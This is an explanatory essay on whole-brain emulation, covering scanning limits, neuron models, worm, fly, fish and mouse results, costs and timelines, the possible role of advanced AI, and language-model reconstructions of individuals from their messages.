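In another version, machines smaller than a cell sit beside the neurons, learn how each one responds, and take over their work one neuron at a time. Replacing the brain's 86 billion neurons in a year would mean replacing about 2,700 every second. The machines would also have to take over hundreds of trillions of synapses, or several million a second.

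Heat would limit this version too. A brain runs on about 20 watts, which is about a quarter of a billionth of a watt per neuron and far less per synapse. Schons estimates that even a simple digital neuron needs one to ten million operations a second. On today's AI chips, 86 billion such neurons would produce tens of kilowatts of heat, which would be fatal inside a skull. Moravec's version keeps the computer outside the skull, but it needs a connection for every fibre crossing the boundary between the model and the remaining brain.

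No machine can yet replace an individual neuron in a living human brain. Cochlear implants replace a damaged part of the inner ear by stimulating the auditory nerve, and other implants read signals from the brain or send pulses into it. Schons puts the usual upper limit for an implanted electrode array at about 1,000 neurons. These devices work alongside the brain and do not move the person's memories.

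Living tissue is another possible replacement. Surgeons have transplanted neurons grown from stem cells into people with Parkinson's disease. The biologist Jean Hébert has proposed replacing an ageing cortex in small pieces, slowly enough for the rest of the brain to train each new piece. The new tissue would not contain the old tissue's memories, and nobody has shown that a person's memories would move into it. The result would still be a biological brain, so making an upload would require reading it or replacing it again.

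Surgeons cannot yet reliably reconnect even a severed spinal cord. *Six wild ideas for perpetuating your mind* (2026) describes how the neurosurgeon Robert White transplanted a monkey's head onto another monkey's body in 1970. The head could move its eyes and mouth but never controlled the body. The surgeon Sergio Canavero and colleagues now report that three pigs walked unsteadily after the team cut and fused their spinal cords, but other specialists are unconvinced. Gradual uploading would require far more precise connections throughout the brain.

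### Scanning without damage

The most appealing option would be a scanner that Irene could lie in for an afternoon and then walk away from. Hospital MRI works like this, but it cannot be made sharp enough to show synapses. MRI detects a faint signal from the hydrogen in water, and a voxel 10 nanometres wide contains 10^15 times less water than one a millimetre wide. The signal-to-noise ratio improves only with the square root of the scanning time, so making up for the lost signal would take 10^30 times as long. Water molecules also drift about a micrometre in a thousandth of a second, which is a hundred times the width of the smaller voxel. X-rays can show much finer detail than MRI, but the dose needed to image synapses throughout a living brain would kill the patient.

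Recording neurons' activity is easier than seeing their structure, but only near the brain's surface. Light scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes can follow at most about a million neurons in a patch a few millimetres wide. Surgeons must first expose the brain, and researchers must make the neurons produce a fluorescent sensor. Electrodes can go deeper, but each one damages the tissue it passes through. Recording every neuron in a human brain would take 86 million devices if each recorded 1,000 neurons.

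The data rate is another obstacle. Schons assumes 200 measurements a second for each neuron, or 17.2 trillion a second for a human brain. Today's best optical recordings capture about 20 million a second, by sampling a million cells 20 times a second. In the 1980s, electrodes could sample perhaps five cells 200 times a second, so the rate has grown about 20,000-fold in 40 years. At the same pace, the remaining 860,000-fold increase would take about 55 years, even if someone found a way to reach the deep neurons.

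Even a complete recording might not be enough. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that several different models often fit passive recordings of neurons equally well. A synapse that helps store Irene's memory of a childhood holiday may do nothing distinctive while she lies in the scanner thinking about lunch. To find out what it does, researchers would have to stimulate neurons and see how others respond, which requires more access to the living brain. They could record and stimulate the neurons they can reach while she is alive, then preserve and slice her brain after she dies.

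## What would it take to make a scan run, and how well has it worked in animals?

To turn a finished scan of Irene's brain into a running model, somebody would have to attach an equation to every neuron and synapse, then find the numbers each equation needs. Schons estimates that even one digital neuron with a few synapses has hundreds of these numbers, and a detailed one often has millions.

He thinks researchers still can't emulate small brains because they lack the data to set these numbers. Computing power is not the obstacle, since a single chip from the 1980s could simulate about 2,000 simple neurons, and a roundworm has only about 300.

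### A neuron as an equation

The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron is one of the simplest models that produces spikes. It treats the cell's membrane as an electrical circuit that collects charge and slowly leaks it:

τ du/dt = −(u − u_rest) + R·I(t)

Here u is the voltage across the membrane, and u_rest is the value u settles at when no signals arrive. I is the incoming current, R is the membrane's resistance, and τ sets how slowly the charge leaks away. When u reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike and the model resets u to a lower value.

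Suppose a neuron has a resting voltage of −65 millivolts, a threshold of −50 and a τ of 20 milliseconds. A steady current strong enough to raise the voltage by 10 millivolts never makes it fire, because the voltage levels off at −55. A current twice as strong pushes the voltage over the threshold after about 28 milliseconds. If the voltage then drops back to −65 and the current continues, the neuron fires about 36 times a second. In a network, each neuron's spikes add to or subtract from the current flowing into the neurons its synapses connect to.

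This model gives the whole cell a single voltage, so it has no branches. A real neuron's branches can produce local spikes, which change how the cell responds to its inputs. The model also leaves out the channels that let charged atoms through the membrane, and it cannot fire in bursts as many real neurons do.

The models that Zanichelli and colleagues describe form a ladder of levels of detail, much like the one in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap:

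| Model | What it represents | Operations per neuron for each millisecond simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | one voltage and a threshold | 4–40 |
| Izhikevich | a voltage and a recovery process, which allows bursts | 10–40 if run coarsely, up to thousands if run accurately |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | sodium and potassium channels | a few hundred to well over 1,000 |
| Multi-compartment | branches with their own voltages and channels | rises with the number of compartments |
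| Molecular dynamics | individual atoms | impractical even for one neuron |

Simulations of individual atoms usually cover less than a millionth of a second, while an ion channel can take a thousandth of a second or longer to open, so nobody expects to emulate a brain that way. Researchers haven't settled which of the other levels of detail to use, and the choice greatly affects how much computing power an emulation needs. Zanichelli and colleagues report that two to five compartments per neuron may be enough in many situations, but they think only experiments can settle how much detail a faithful emulation needs.

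### From structure to function

Some of the missing numbers can be estimated from a neuron's appearance. Holler and colleagues (2021) combined electrical recordings from slices of mouse cortex with electron microscopy and found that a synapse's size reliably predicts its strength. This is encouraging for uploading because a scan of a dead brain shows the size of every synapse.

Other evidence is less encouraging. Randi and colleagues (2023) used light to activate neurons in the heads of living worms and recorded which other neurons responded. Signals between the 23,433 pairs of neurons they measured often differed from what the wiring diagram predicted, mainly because neurons also release chemicals outside their synapses, which reach cells they aren't wired to.

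Many of these chemicals are neuromodulators, which change how neurons respond to other signals. Hungry flies often prefer cooler places than well-fed flies do, although a meal presumably does little to a fly's wiring. Neuropeptides are the largest group of neuromodulators. Even the roundworm makes more than 300 of them, and biologists have matched 461 peptide-receptor pairs in the worm. Some neuropeptides act within seconds and others over hours. Researchers have identified between 500 and 850 peptides in the mouse brain, about half of them classical neuropeptides. Zanichelli and colleagues report that brain models still mostly omit neuromodulation.

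Nobody can record a whole mammalian brain, so Zanichelli and colleagues propose learning how structure relates to function in worms, fish and flies, where both can be measured, and then applying what they learn to mammals. This works only if the relationship also holds in mammals. The worm is a doubtful guide, since many of its neurons use smoothly varying signals instead of spikes.

### Update rules

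To form lasting memories, an upload needs rules for updating the strength of its synapses. The oldest family of rules, called Hebbian, strengthens a synapse when the neurons on both sides of it are active together. A stronger synapse makes the two neurons fire together more often, which strengthens it again, so modellers have to add a mechanism to prevent runaway growth.

A more precise version of the rule depends on timing. If a spike arrives at a synapse tens of milliseconds before the receiving neuron fires, the synapse gets stronger, and if it arrives just after, the synapse gets weaker. This rule doesn't reproduce what happens when neurons fire at different rates or in bursts. Newer rules account for several spikes at once, or for the calcium that flows into the cell. Brains also grow new connections and drop old ones over days or weeks, and Zanichelli and colleagues say the field largely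 cannot track these changes reliably.

Mistakes in the update rules could be hard to notice. If the synapses in Irene's upload strengthened slightly too easily, it might pass every test in its first week and then lose her old memories over the following year. Researchers have very little to check such a model against, because even the longest recordings of any animal's neurons cover less than a hundredth of its life.

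### Memory and money

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simple model of a mouse brain would need 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory per neuron, or one to two terabytes in total, and about 10^14 operations a second. A single top-end GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI, can do that many operations. But in 2025 the largest GPU held only 288 gigabytes, so the model would need several.

Schons estimates that simulating a mouse brain would take about 20 GPUs and a human brain 20,000, with every neuron modeled as simply as possible. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse's. If one GPU can do the arithmetic for a mouse, then about 1,200 could do it for a human, and the other 18,800 would be needed for their memory. Even so, the GPUs would spend most of their time moving data.

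If each GPU costs $2 an hour to rent, 20,000 of them cost $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year. An hour of the upload's experience would cost $40,000 if the model ran in real time. At 1/120 of real time, roughly the speed of the largest attempt so far, it would cost $4.8 million.

Simulating neurons in more detail would take more computing power. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that running a biophysically detailed model of a human brain in real time would need an exascale computer, which does at least 10^18 operations a second.

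### Why the worm is still unsolved

The roundworm *C. elegans* seems like the obvious place to start because it has only about 300 neurons and has had a wiring diagram since 1986. That diagram took 15 years to make and combined data from five animals, including a larva and a male. Biologists have since mapped about ten more worms. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, as many as 40 to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex, and nobody knows how much this matters for a model.

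The worm's neural activity is also hard to record. Schons reports that the best recordings capture about half of its neurons when it is held still and less than a third when it can crawl. A crawling worm's head swings nearly twice its own width every second, and its body twists into shapes that tracking software cannot follow. Researchers have measured the electrical properties of only a few of its neurons.

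OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, built a detailed digital worm that crawls. In the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals pass from the neurons to the body but not back, so the worm cannot react to what it touches. A newer model called BAAIWorm (2024) adds this feedback. It has 136 neurons with realistic shapes and 14 kinds of ion channel, and it zigzags towards an attractive chemical like a real worm. However, its makers checked only five of the neurons against electrical recordings of single cells, and they adjusted the properties of the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings from living worms.

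BAAIWorm's lifelike crawling is therefore weak evidence that a connectome contains enough information. The optimisation could have found one of many sets of synapses that produce the same zigzag. The model also covers fewer than half of the worm's neurons and only one type of behaviour.

Simeon and colleagues (2024) left out the biology and trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. The networks predicted the worms' neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. Extending the prediction from 20 time steps to 180 would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. Even then, the result would be a simulation in the strict sense, since its internal workings need not resemble the worm's.

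### The fruit fly

The best evidence that wiring can produce behaviour comes from the fruit fly. In 2024 the FlyWire project published the connectome of an adult female's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, after 33 person-years of proofreading. Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) modelled more than 127,000 of these neurons with leaky integrate-and-fire equations. They used predictions of which neurotransmitter each neuron releases to decide whether it excites or inhibits the neurons it connects to.

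The researchers adjusted only one number to fit the fly's known responses, a general scale for how strongly synapses act. They set it so that stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second would drive a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's mouthparts at about 80% of its maximum rate. The other values came from earlier measurements, and with these values fixed, the wiring determined the model's other responses.

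The team then activated different sensory neurons in the model and compared the results with real flies. In some experiments they recorded the flies' neurons, and in others they silenced or activated neurons to see whether behaviour changed as predicted. The model was right in 91% of 164 predictions. It also predicted that a little-understood group of taste neurons inhibits feeding, which was a new finding.

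The score is impressive because the model had only one adjustable number, which left little room to fit the answers after the fact. But it applies mainly to two circuits that biologists already understood well, for feeding and for cleaning the antennae. Every neuron in the model is silent until stimulated, unlike in a living brain, and the synapses never change. The survey that reports the 91% figure is by Zanichelli and four colleagues, including Shiu.

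Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) used wiring differently, to model the part of the fly's brain that detects motion. They fixed the connections according to anatomy, but trained the strengths and other properties of each cell type until the network could tell which way things were moving in film clips. The trained network reproduced known properties of the fly's motion-detecting neurons. The network performed much worse when the team disrupted the wiring or swapped excitation for inhibition, which suggests that its performance depended on the correct connectome.

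### A fly with a body

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems attracted a lot of attention with a video of a virtual fly that walks towards slices of banana, stops to clean dust off itself and starts to eat. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes how the team, which included Shiu, connected his brain model and Lappalainen's visual model to NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation of a fly's body with 87 joints.

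The system runs in a loop. When a leg touches something sweet, the software activates the matching taste neurons in the brain model. It calculates the brain's response and reads the activity of a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body. The body then moves for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses, and the loop starts again.

The brain model controls the legs indirectly. One pair of descending neurons steers, another neuron sets the forward speed, and separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, turn these commands into leg movements. The company compares this to predicting where a car will go from the positions of the steering wheel and pedals. A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons. The company used only a few and chose by hand how strongly their activity should affect the body.

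The natural-looking walk is therefore poor evidence about the brain model, since a controller trained on real walking would probably look natural with almost any sensible steering. A more informative test would be to scramble the connectome and see whether the fly still found the banana. Eon Systems reports no such test, but it acknowledges other limitations. The visual input hardly affects the fly's behaviour, and the model largely lacks learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger. The company says that its fly does not prove that structure alone can produce a fly's full range of behaviour.

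Better maps could replace some of the hand-made parts. The 2024 brain map left out the fly's ventral nerve cord, which does much the same job as our spinal cord. Berg and colleagues (2025) have released a complete map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with about 166,000 neurons, about 33,000 of them in the cord. Another project is mapping a female. Modellers could use such a map to trace a command from the brain through the cord towards the muscles, though they would still have to work out how strongly each muscle responds.

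### Fish, mice and people

Larval zebrafish are transparent, so researchers can record activity across nearly the whole brain. The ZAPBench benchmark uses two hours of recordings from a single fish, covering more than 70,000 of its roughly 100,000 neurons while it responded to moving patterns and flashes of light. Models use 10 seconds of activity to predict the next 30. Longer predictions remain difficult, and in one attempt, training a model on two other fish first did not help.

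The benchmark gives modellers an objective score, but the recording takes only about one measurement a second, around a hundred times too slow for the fastest neurons. A model can also score well while using none of the fish's wiring. In September 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues expected researchers to finish the connectome of the same fish in about a year. Modellers could then compare predictions made with and without the wiring.

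A smaller fish study has already tried something similar. Vishwanathan and colleagues (2024) mapped about 3,000 neurons and 75,000 synapses in one fish's brainstem, in a region that helps hold the eyes in position. A very simple model built from this wiring correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position, as measured in 20 other fish.

In mammals, researchers have mapped only fragments of the brain. The MICrONS project recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex over 14 sessions, then imaged a cubic millimetre of the same tissue, about 0.2% of the mouse's brain. The block contains about 120,000 neurons, and software has detected 523 million synapses in it, but by January 2025 people had proofread only about 1,700 of the long fibres that carry the neurons' output. The cubic millimetre of human cortex that the Harvard team imaged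 is less than a millionth of a human brain. It contains about 16,000 neurons, and people had fully proofread 104 of them when the data were first released.

Both samples are useful for studying how neurons connect. The mouse sample also shows how connected neurons behaved while the animal was alive, so it can help researchers learn how function follows from structure in a mammal. But most of the synapses on a neuron in the block may belong to fibres from outside it, and anyone modelling the block has to guess what signals those fibres carried.

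### The 86-billion-neuron simulation

The Fudan University simulation has as many neurons as a human brain, each simulated with a version of the integrate-and-fire model. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, it ran on 14,012 GPUs with 47.8 trillion synapses, and was between 65 and about 119 times slower than real time, depending on how often the neurons fired. Schons says it covered about five minutes of brain time. At the slowest speed, simulating those five minutes would have taken around ten hours.

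The scans that supplied its structure divided the brain into cubes three millimetres wide, each of which would contain about two million neurons on average. The scans gave the density of neurons in each cube and the likely strength of the links between cubes, and the software filled in the individual connections at random. The data did not include the scanned man's childhood memories.

The team then adjusted the model until its activity resembled brain scans of people looking at pictures. The model's activity correlated with the scans at above 0.98 in the regions that received the input and at 0.75 across the whole cortex. After further training, the model also rated how emotional the pictures were, and its ratings correlated with people's at 0.655. The team had tuned the model to data of this kind, so these results are less striking than they sound. They show that a supercomputer can run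 86 billion simple neurons and that the network can be fitted to coarse measurements of a human brain, but fitting it to a second person with a similar scan would have produced almost the same model.

### A test of whether structure is enough

Shiu's fly model and Vishwanathan's fish model each used wiring from one animal, and the teams tested them against other animals. Their success suggests that the wiring common to a species can help predict much of how its members behave. Uploading depends on the differences between individuals, which these models were not designed to capture.

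Flies would suit a stricter test. Even genetically identical flies differ in habits that last for days, such as a preference for turning left or right, and flies can also remember bad experiences. Researchers could teach some flies to avoid a smell, record each fly's turning habit, and then scan all of their brains. A second team, which did not know which flies had been trained, would build a model of each brain from its scan, using rules worked out beforehand on other animals and no recordings from the test flies.

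If the models correctly identified the trained flies and predicted which way each one tended to turn, that would show that a scan can capture an individual's memories and habits. The models would have to do better than models built from a different fly's connectome, because otherwise the result might only reflect what flies have in common. A more complete test would also include situations the flies had never faced and check whether the models went on to learn as real flies do. Only a result like that would show that structure alone is enough to reproduce a particular animal, and nobody has achieved it, even for a worm.

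## Would superhuman AI make uploading possible, and how soon?

AI already does part of the work that uploading requires, mainly tracing neurons. More capable AI could take over more of it, but some steps depend on chemicals soaking into tissue or cells growing in a dish, and greater intelligence would do little to speed those up.

### Tracing and proofreading

The clearest measured gain comes from PATHFINDER, the Google Research program that cuts proofreading about 80-fold. Schons gives its rate as 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour. If that means an hour of a proofreader's time, proofreading a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres would still take about 3,700 person-years. Google Research has since added artificial neuron shapes to its software's training data, which reduced errors by 4.4%. It estimates that this would save 157 person-years on a whole mouse brain, which implies a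 total of about 3,600 person-years, close to the first figure.

If the work scales with volume, proofreading a human brain would take about nine million person-years. Two more successive improvements, each as large as PATHFINDER's, would cut that to about 1,400. For comparison, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, the paper that describes the male fly's map, reports that 29 experts spent an estimated 44 person-years proofreading that map over three years.

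Other recent results are more modest. *Autoproof* (2025) describes a program that learned from proofreaders' decisions and then joined some fragments automatically in a real reconstruction. *Probe-EM* (2026) reports a tracing method that cut manual proofreading time by 33.4%. In *ConnectomeBench2* (2026), Brown, Farkas and colleagues released more than 716,000 expert proofreading decisions on fly, zebrafish, mouse and human tissue for others to use as training data.

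General-purpose models are much weaker at this. *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models on Synapse and Neuron Proofreading in Connectomics* (2026) tested 21 models that answer questions about images. Without examples to learn from, most of the 19 open models did no better than chance, and many gave the same answer every time. The two closed models beat chance at proofreading neurons. Tracing seems to improve mainly through specialised programs trained on human decisions, so better tracing may not require superhuman AI.

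Better proofreading software eventually stops reducing the total cost much, because other costs, such as imaging, remain. In the Wellcome Trust's estimate for a mouse brain, an 80-fold cut in proofreading costs would bring them down to about $90–260 million, and the total, including imaging, to about $290–560 million. Eliminating the remaining proofreading costs would save only a third to a half of that total.

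AI could also help fit models to data and choose experiments. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that fitting can take a lot of computing power, but they estimate only how much is needed to run an emulation. Good software could pick the experiments that best distinguish between rival models, so a laboratory would need fewer. It could not recover unrecorded information, and each experiment would still take as long as the cells and chemicals require. Schons expects AI to speed up some steps enormously but doubts that these gains will multiply, because the work has dozens of interdependent steps, many of which involve handling tissue.

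### How long after general AI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates how long a human emulation would take if AGI arrived tomorrow. It assumes that superintelligent AI, which is far more capable than people, would make tracing and proofreading essentially free. The remaining steps are mostly physical:

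| Step | Time | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Working out how neurons respond and change | 3–12 months | each batch of lab-grown neurons takes 1–3 months to mature, and researchers need two to four batches |
| Testing the whole method on a mouse | 2–4 months | every failed attempt costs weeks or months |
| Scanning a human brain | 2–4 months | chemical preparation alone takes several weeks |

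Each step largely has to wait for the one before, so together they would take 7 to 20 months. The memo's own estimate is about six months if everything works the first time and somebody spends around $10 billion on equipment. It gives more than a year as a more realistic estimate, and its summary allows for several years. Its author used the AI model Claude for many of the calculations and calls them rough.

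Some of the assumptions look optimistic. The timeline starts when AGI arrives, but the time savings come from superintelligence, so any gap between the two adds to the wait. The scan also depends on a microscope that doesn't exist yet, which would combine the fast optics of one current system with the fine detail of another. By the memo's calculation, 16,000 of these could scan a human brain in a year, so a three-month scan would take 64,000. Manufacturers now make a few hundred comparable research microscopes a year, so production would have to expand enormously while the neurons were still growing.

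Nobody knows how many experiments it would take to learn the update rules. Each experiment would involve growing a neuron, stimulating it, waiting, and then destroying it to see what had changed. The memo estimates that a million of these measurements would cost about $100 million and that 100 million would cost $5–10 billion. Researchers could instead simulate the molecules inside a synapse on a computer, but this currently costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much per measurement. Superhuman AI might help most here, since better algorithms could make the simulations cheaper without more lab work. According to the memo, at least one batch of real neurons would probably still be needed as a check.

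The schedule also ends once an emulation is running, before anyone could know whether it stays accurate over the long term. A few months of tests on mice could easily miss an error in the update rules that slowly damaged memories. Running the mouse model faster than real time would not solve this, because the living mice it has to match still age at the normal rate. A year therefore seems more like the minimum time to a first attempt, and a cautious person would probably wait longer before volunteering.

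### Could AI invent a better scanner?

According to the memo, even a superintelligence probably could not find a fundamentally better way to read a brain. Any method would have to extract petabytes (millions of gigabytes) of information unique to one person from 1.2 litres of tissue, while resolving details as small as 15 nanometres.

It considers two alternatives to slicing and finds both far from practical. X-rays can image fixed tissue in blocks at a resolution better than 40 nanometres, but only in samples tens of micrometres across. At current speeds, imaging a human brain this way would take millions of years. Viruses could instead put a genetic barcode into each neuron, so that researchers could work out the connections by sequencing. But the viruses would have to infect every neuron in a living brain, and the result would lack much of the spatial and molecular detail that images provide.

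People who expect more from superintelligence can point to nanoscale recording devices, which would enter a living brain and measure it from inside. The memo mentions these only in passing, and its author admits not trying very hard to think of other approaches. Its main objection is that no known channel could carry so much data out of a living brain without damaging the tissue.

The memo's own numbers weaken this objection. It estimates that a human connectome contains about 2 petabytes of structured information. Sending that out over a year would take about 540 million bits a second, roughly the speed of a fast home internet connection. The raw images from a conventional scan are about 500,000 times larger, so the devices would have to identify the synapses themselves and transmit only the results. They would also have to reach well over a hundred trillion synapses, track each one's location,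 and avoid overheating the brain, and nobody has built anything close to this.

Recording devices would also help with the update rules. A scan of dead tissue captures only one moment, but devices that stayed in place would show the same synapses changing over days or weeks. They could shorten both the first and the last step in the table, and Irene would not have to die for her brain to be read. The memo's case against devices inside the head is much weaker than its strong case against scanners outside it. But even a superintelligence would have to manufacture the devices and test them in animals, so this route would take time too.

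### Forecasts without superhuman AI

Schons, who led the 2025 survey of the field, gives dates he calls optimistic. He expects an accurate emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly or a larval fish, within three to eight years. If that works, a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He says the mouse could easily take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer, which would put a human emulation as late as the late 2090s.

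The US National Institutes of Health has a project to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete mouse connectome by 2033. If the project falls far behind schedule, Schons's date for the mouse will probably be too early.

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to calculate a date by running 100,000 imaginary futures on a computer. In each one, emulation arrives when the slowest of its requirements does:

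T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

For hardware, the program randomly picks a level of biological detail and a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion, then finds the year in which that budget buys enough computing power. For the other two terms, the program has serious research on scanning begin within 30 years. Scanning takes about a decade from then, and the time neuroscience takes is much more uncertain. Half of the successful futures had an emulation by 2064, and only 2.4% had one before 2040. The 2064 figure comes from this paper, though writers sometimes credit it to the earlier 2008 roadmap.

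The answer depends heavily on the assumed price of computing. Sandberg's main version uses a curve that eventually flattens out. *Computing cost floor soon*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog, objected that the model makes the price reach a permanent floor too early, with the curves getting close to it by about 2040. Sandberg also published results for a price that keeps falling exponentially:

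| Price of computing | Middle half of the dates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Flattening curve, older data | 2047–2074 | 2059 |
| Flattening curve, newer data | 2053–2080 | 2064 |
| Steady exponential fall | 2101–2129 | 2115 |

Removing the floor pushed the predicted date of emulation later, because the exponential curve followed the slow long-run trend and missed the faster progress after 2000. This choice of curve moved the median date by about 50 years. Hardware was the last requirement to arrive in 56% of the main version's futures, and in a fifth of all runs computers never became good enough. But renting enough chips for a very simple human-scale model already costs about $350 million a year, which is within Sandberg's budget. If such a simple model is enough, the date depends on scanning and neuroscience, where his inputs are guesses, as he says himself. He advises treating the predictions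 with great caution.

Ray Kurzweil's forecasts also started from hardware. According to *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* he multiplied 10^16 synaptic events a second by 1,000 calculations each, and concluded that emulating a brain would take 10^19 calculations a second. Zanichelli and colleagues arrived at about the same number twenty years later, but Kurzweil's estimate, like Moravec's, covers only the hardware. He also thought that 10^16 calculations a second would be enough to match what each brain region does without copying its neurons, and expected AGI in the 2020s or 2030s.

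### Which is likely to come first?

Most forecasts put AGI before human emulation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that prediction markets and models based on computing power now centre on the 2030s for AGI. Some heads of leading AI laboratories expect it within one to four years. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a study of expert forecasts, suggests that human emulation may never be possible and, if it is, will probably come in the distant future or after AGI, though AI could bring it forward.

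The memo goes further and finds essentially no overlap between the two sets of dates, which is a little too strong. Sarma and colleagues cite a large survey whose median date for machines that outperform people at every task is 2047, about the same as Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation. The same survey's median for the full automation of labour is 2116, half a century after Sandberg's main median. Emulation could come first if AI progress stalled, if governments halted it, or if emulation received funding on the scale AI does now.

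If AGI comes before emulation, forecasts that leave it out are of little use. If AGI and then superintelligence arrive in 2035, the memo's schedule would allow a human emulation in the late 2030s, a decade before Schons's date, assuming somebody wants one enough to pay for it. By the memo's guess, spending an extra $100 million before AGI would bring emulation forward by only about nine days, because advanced AI would soon redo most of the work.

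### From a human brain to a particular person

None of these dates is for uploading Irene. Schons expects the first emulations to be generic because no single animal or person can supply all the data a model needs. Researchers would have to combine recordings and molecular measurements from many individuals. The memo supports this view and interprets the forecast as describing a brain whose synapses don't change, which might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes.

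A generic human emulation would still need a wiring diagram, most likely one donor's connectome. Technicians would then fill in the missing numbers with averages from other people. The emulation might remember some of the donor's life if memories are stored mainly in the connections and their strengths. If memories depend on details lost in the averaging, it might have some kind of human mind without any real person's memories.

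To upload a particular person, technicians would need a scan of that person, and they might also need to adjust the update rules. According to the memo, antidepressants change how people process emotion, and a difference of one amino acid in an enzyme called COMT measurably affects how people think. An upload with slightly wrong rules could therefore be recognisably Irene but learn differently or have a different temperament. If molecular simulations worked, a computer could predict Irene's proteins from her genes and derive her rules from those with little extra work. Otherwise, researchers might have to repeat some of the experiments on neurons with different genes.

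They would also need something to check the result against, such as recordings of Irene's brain and tests of her memory from when she was alive. If technicians learned after slicing her brain that they had missed an important receptor, they could not go back and measure it. Irene would do better not to go first, and if her brain was well preserved, it could stay in storage until the method had worked on other people.

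## Can a language model reconstruct a person from their records?

If nobody preserves Irene's brain, her family will still have her letters, text messages and birthday videos. A language model can use them to write much as she did, for a few cents a message. Researchers have only recently begun to measure how much of a person such a reconstruction captures.

### How people make one

Enthusiasts began collecting records long before software could do much with them. The sociologist William Sims Bainbridge (2006) listed design principles for "personality capture". He pointed out that people who fill in a personality questionnaire about themselves may be describing their self-image, so asking people who know them well might be more objective. His article appeared in a journal of the Terasem movement, which Martine Rothblatt founded. Rothblatt calls a person's collected records a "mindfile" and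 expects future software to turn it into a conscious mind. In 2010 Hanson Robotics built BINA48, a talking robot head, using a mindfile of Rothblatt's wife, Bina. It could answer questions, but it predated large language models.

*Sideloading* (Turchin and Sitelew, 2024) describes a method that needs only a long prompt. The name comes from Greg Egan's novel *Zendegi*, in which a dying father tries to leave his son a model of himself. Turchin listed facts about himself and ranked them by how well they predict his behaviour. His age and native language rank high, and the name of his literature teacher ranks low. The top few hundred facts go into the prompt, which the model reads in full every time. Less predictive memories go into a database that the model can search, and old chat logs give it examples of his style. He then talks to the model and corrects it. After about a month, he guessed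 that it got 70% of facts right, captured 20% of his style and personality, and had almost none of his original ideas.

Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, reconstructed their lead author from 434,085 messages sent and received between 2013 and 2024. He also took a 120-question personality test, described his writing habits and spent an hour on a 2,400-word autobiography. Software split the messages into short chunks. Using a technique called retrieval, it found the 50 chunks most similar to the current conversation and passed them to the model Gemini 1.5 Pro, along with the autobiography and the personality and writing profiles. Each reply cost 3.9 cents, and the program typed at human speed.

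Retrieval leaves the language model unchanged, whereas fine-tuning alters its weights by training it further on the person's messages. *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on ten years of one volunteer's messages. Fine-tuning captured his casual style better and retrieval captured his opinions better, so the best imitations combined the two.

### Predicting someone's answers

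The most widely cited result comes from Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults about their lives for around two hours each. A language model then read each transcript and predicted how that person would answer questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. In the first version of the study, the model matched people's answers 85% as well as people matched their own answers two weeks later.

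This doesn't mean that the model got 85% of the answers right. A later version of the study, which used Claude Opus 5.5, gives the raw figures:

| Source of the predicted answers | Answers matched | Compared with people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everybody | 59.3% | 75% |
| Model with demographic facts only | 60.4% | 76% |
| Model with the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
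| Model with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

The last column is the same kind of ratio as the famous 85%. Someone who knew nothing about a participant and always gave the most popular answer would score 75%, so the interview adds about 12 points. For the first version of the study, *Identity from the Outside* (2026) puts the gain at roughly 15 points over demographic facts alone. Deleting a random 80% of each transcript lowered raw accuracy by only about two percentage points, so a short conversation may provide most of the benefit. The interviews did not improve predictions of how people would behave in games played for real money.

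Researchers at Columbia University ran a harder test. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, asked 2,058 Americans about 500 questions each. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, then invited these people back for 19 new studies that measured 164 outcomes, such as how willing they were to share an article. They ran the same studies on each person's "digital twin", a language model given all of that person's earlier answers.

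For each outcome, Peng and colleagues checked whether people with higher scores also had twins with higher scores. The average correlation was 0.20, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring it gives 0.04, so the twins accounted for about 4% of the variation between people. For twins given only 14 demographic facts, the correlation was 0.145. The full twins' answers were 74.8% accurate on average, by a measure that gives credit for near misses, compared with 74.6% for the demographic twins and 62.9% for random answers.

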